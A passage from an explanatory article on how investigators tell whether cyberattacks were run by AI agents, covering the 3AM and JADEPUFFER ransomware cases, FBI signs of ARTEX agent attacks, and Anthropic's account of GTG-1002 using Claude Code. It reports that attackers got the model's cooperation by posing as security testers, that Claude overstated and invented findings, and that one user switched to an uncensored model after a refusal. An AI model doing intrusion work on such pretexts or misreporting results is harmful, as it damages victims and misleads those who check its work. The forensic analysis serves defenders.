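The evidence that a model wrote the retries is fairly good, but it doesn't show that a model was running them. The evidence that a person chose the tasks is weaker than it looks, because a gap of several minutes might only mean that a command took a long time. The linking of the domains doesn't settle the matter either. Coker reports that the researchers saw it as the clearest example of the hybrid approach, but Baciu argues that this repetitive work suits a model, and he calls that "interpretation and not a finding".

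A person could also have produced the mistake and the numbered revisions, so they have the same weakness as the signs of AI authorship in malware. People number their drafts, and someone following a guide to another version of Veeam could have used the wrong port. Northwave's *How AI is changing the ransomware kill chain* describes another ransomware case with a surprisingly large set of scripts, many of them tailored to the victim, even though the attacker had already reached the goal by other means. Extra scripts take little effort to produce with a model, so this is a reason to suspect that the attacker used one. But it is evidence about who wrote the scripts, and a person may have chosen when to run them.

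### Faster attacks

A much faster attack would leave less time for a person to direct it. In July 2026 Sysdig disclosed JADEPUFFER, which it called the first documented ransomware operation that an AI agent had carried out from start to finish. According to Campus Technology's *Cybersecurity Researchers Identify First Fully Autonomous AI-Driven Ransomware Attack* (2026), Sysdig said no human typed commands or directed individual steps once the attack was underway.

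Trend Micro reports that the attacker created an administrator account but could not log in because the password hash, the scrambled version of a password that a system stores, was badly formed. The attacker identified the problem, deleted the account, generated a correct hash, recreated the account and confirmed that it worked, all in about 31 seconds. In the 3AM case, a single new command took longer.

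A person pasting from a chatbot would have struggled to complete so many steps in half a minute. A prepared script could have done so, but only if its author had expected this fault. The attacker also rewrote part of its own code when a storage service returned data in an unexpected format. With more than 600 separate payloads in a short period, JADEPUFFER is a stronger case for an agent than 3AM. By comparison, the 3AM retries look slow for an automated loop, though a slow model or a delay in returning results could explain that.

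### Signs listed by the FBI

American investigators look for similar behaviour. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (5 December 2026) lists three common characteristics of attacks by AI agents: the agents make decisions faster, quickly modify failed requests, and use newly discovered credentials. The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because a Trump administration executive order told agencies to use the term, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

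The December notice updates a November advisory about ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI agents to break into systems. Its developer released it in July 2026 for authorised security testing and withdrew it in October after reports of abuse, but copies remain available. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces the November advisory, which says little about recognising the attacks beyond the large amount of conspicuous traffic they generate. The December notice adds more specific signs, such as the word "artex" in file names or in the label a program sends to identify itself, and new account names created within seconds.

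The name is the most specific of these signs, but an attacker can change it, and the FBI warns that some falsify the identifying label. The behaviour is less specific because ordinary scanning and password-guessing programs also send rapid requests, and the FBI says quick queries to several services may come from ARTEX or other AI agents. Changing a failed request is better evidence if the change fits the error, for the same reason as in the 3AM case.

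The notice lists 102 internet addresses (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). The FBI advises defenders to check them against other evidence, because a cloud company may have since reassigned an address to a harmless customer.

Recognising ARTEX doesn't identify the attacker either. The November advisory says various malicious actors use it, and a security team might be running it with the network owner's permission.

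### Anthropic's view of a campaign

The victim's network records the commands that arrive, but usually not the discussion that produced them. The company that runs the model may have a record of that discussion. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which the attackers used the company's own model, Claude. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002.

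The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Their system, built around Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. To get Claude to cooperate, they claimed to work for legitimate security companies and to be testing defences.

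Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting a network to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials to go further, and the choice of which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data, and a person spent five to 20 minutes.

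In both examples, the person's share of the time was between 1 and 14 per cent. Anthropic doesn't explain what it counted to reach its overall estimate. The choice matters because people would account for almost none of the commands but most of the important decisions. Mick Baccio, a security adviser at the software company Splunk, described the campaign as "structured human intent, wrapped in automation" (Baccio, in *Anthropic Report Contrasts AI Fears to New AI Efficiencies*), which is compatible with Anthropic's figures.

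Anthropic also used timing as evidence. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations a second, which Anthropic says proves that the model was working autonomously. Nobody could have typed or pasted commands that fast. A victim who saw such traffic would know only that it was automated, and might suspect an ordinary scanner. Anthropic already knew that Claude was involved, so it could use the timing to judge whether a person was handling each step.

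### Why these records are stronger than style

Bitdefender had to infer from the commands that a model was involved. A model provider's records, which the attacker can't edit, contain each request, the model's answer and the time of both. Investigators can compare these records with the victim's logs, which a different party holds. If a model wrote a command at 14:02 and the same command ran on the victim's server a few seconds later, that is much better evidence than a tidy script or a numbered revision.

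However, either side of the conversation may contain false statements. GTG-1002 lied to Claude about who it was, and Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work. A record of a successful intrusion is therefore evidence only of what Claude reported, and an investigator has to check with the victim whether the intrusion succeeded.

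Identifying the person behind an account is a further step. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that Anthropic had "high confidence" in its attribution to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but Anthropic's own report doesn't give the evidence for this and includes no logs, account details or server addresses. Outsiders have to trust a company that sells the model and uses the case to argue for more AI in cyber defence. The report is also awkward for Anthropic because it describes a serious misuse of its product.

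Provider records have since become a regular source. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware research, lists 37 group labels under Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. In June, the company had warned that requests would become less useful for distinguishing dangerous users from others as more people ask for the same techniques. It expected the main difference to be the software that attackers build around a model to link the stages of an attack (Anthropic, June 2026). A provider may have to infer much of that software from the requests the software sends.

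### Logs on the attacker's computer

The attacker's own machine may hold a copy of the conversation with the AI. Programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave prompt logs on the computers where people use them. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026), an August analysis for Cisco Talos, draws on a large collection of these logs.

The logs showed three main uses. Some people had models write malware, some used them to run criminal campaigns on a larger scale, and many used them to search for software flaws. The last group included people hunting for "bug bounties", the rewards companies pay for reported flaws, so a log full of hacking questions doesn't prove that its owner committed a crime.

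Prompt logs can also help investigators judge an attacker's skill, which finished code often doesn't show. Biasini found that beginners could produce malicious programs that worked but had few functions, and that the beginners had trouble improving them. Skilled users got the models to produce much more complex work. An investigator can see from the logs whether the attacker understood an error or just asked the model to fix it.

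A log of this kind might have settled the main uncertainty in the 3AM case. If the model ran inside a tool that could execute commands, the log could show the tool running them. If the intruder used a separate chat window, the log could contain pasted error messages. But anyone who controls the machine can alter or delete the log, so it is more convincing if it matches the victim's logs or the provider's records.

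The control panel of an attack program is another source of evidence. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, 1,608 of them live and open to the internet. The company's researchers could see inside attackers' consoles and found that an attacker could set an initial goal and leave the agents to pursue it, often with very little human involvement. This is more direct evidence of how the human and the AI divided the work than the gaps between commands. The number of systems isn't a count of attackers, since one person can run several and some may belong to legitimate testers.

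| Record | Who can see it | What it can add | When it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's logs | The victim and its investigators | Which commands ran, and when | The machine had no monitoring, or the attacker deleted the logs |
| Provider's records | The company running the model, and anyone it shares them with | Requests, answers and account details | The attacker used another provider or ran the model privately |
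| Prompt log | Whoever gets access to the attacker's computer | The conversation, and perhaps whether a tool ran the commands | Investigators never reach the computer, or the attacker deleted the file |
| Attack program's console | Its operator, and researchers if it is exposed | The goal a person set and what the agents did next | The console is private |

### Where the records run out

Each provider sees only its own part of an attack. Anthropic says it has visibility only into the use of Claude, so it can't tell what GTG-1002 may have done with other models. Biasini describes someone who, after a model refused a request, switched to an uncensored version that completed the task. In a case like that, the first provider might have a record of the refusal but not of the work that followed.

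ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to whichever one the user chooses. The November advisory says that Chinese models are the most common on attacker-controlled consoles, especially cheap DeepSeek models. If an attacker uses DeepSeek's own service, a company in China holds the records, and investigators elsewhere may struggle to obtain them. DeepSeek also publishes models that anyone can download. An attacker who runs one on their own hardware sends no requests to a provider, so the only copy of the conversation may be on that hardware.

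The known cases, like known false flags, are a poor guide to the rest because they likely leave out attackers who run their own models and secure their machines. Bitdefender couldn't tell whether the model in the 3AM attack ran locally or remotely, so it doesn't know whether any provider has a record to check.
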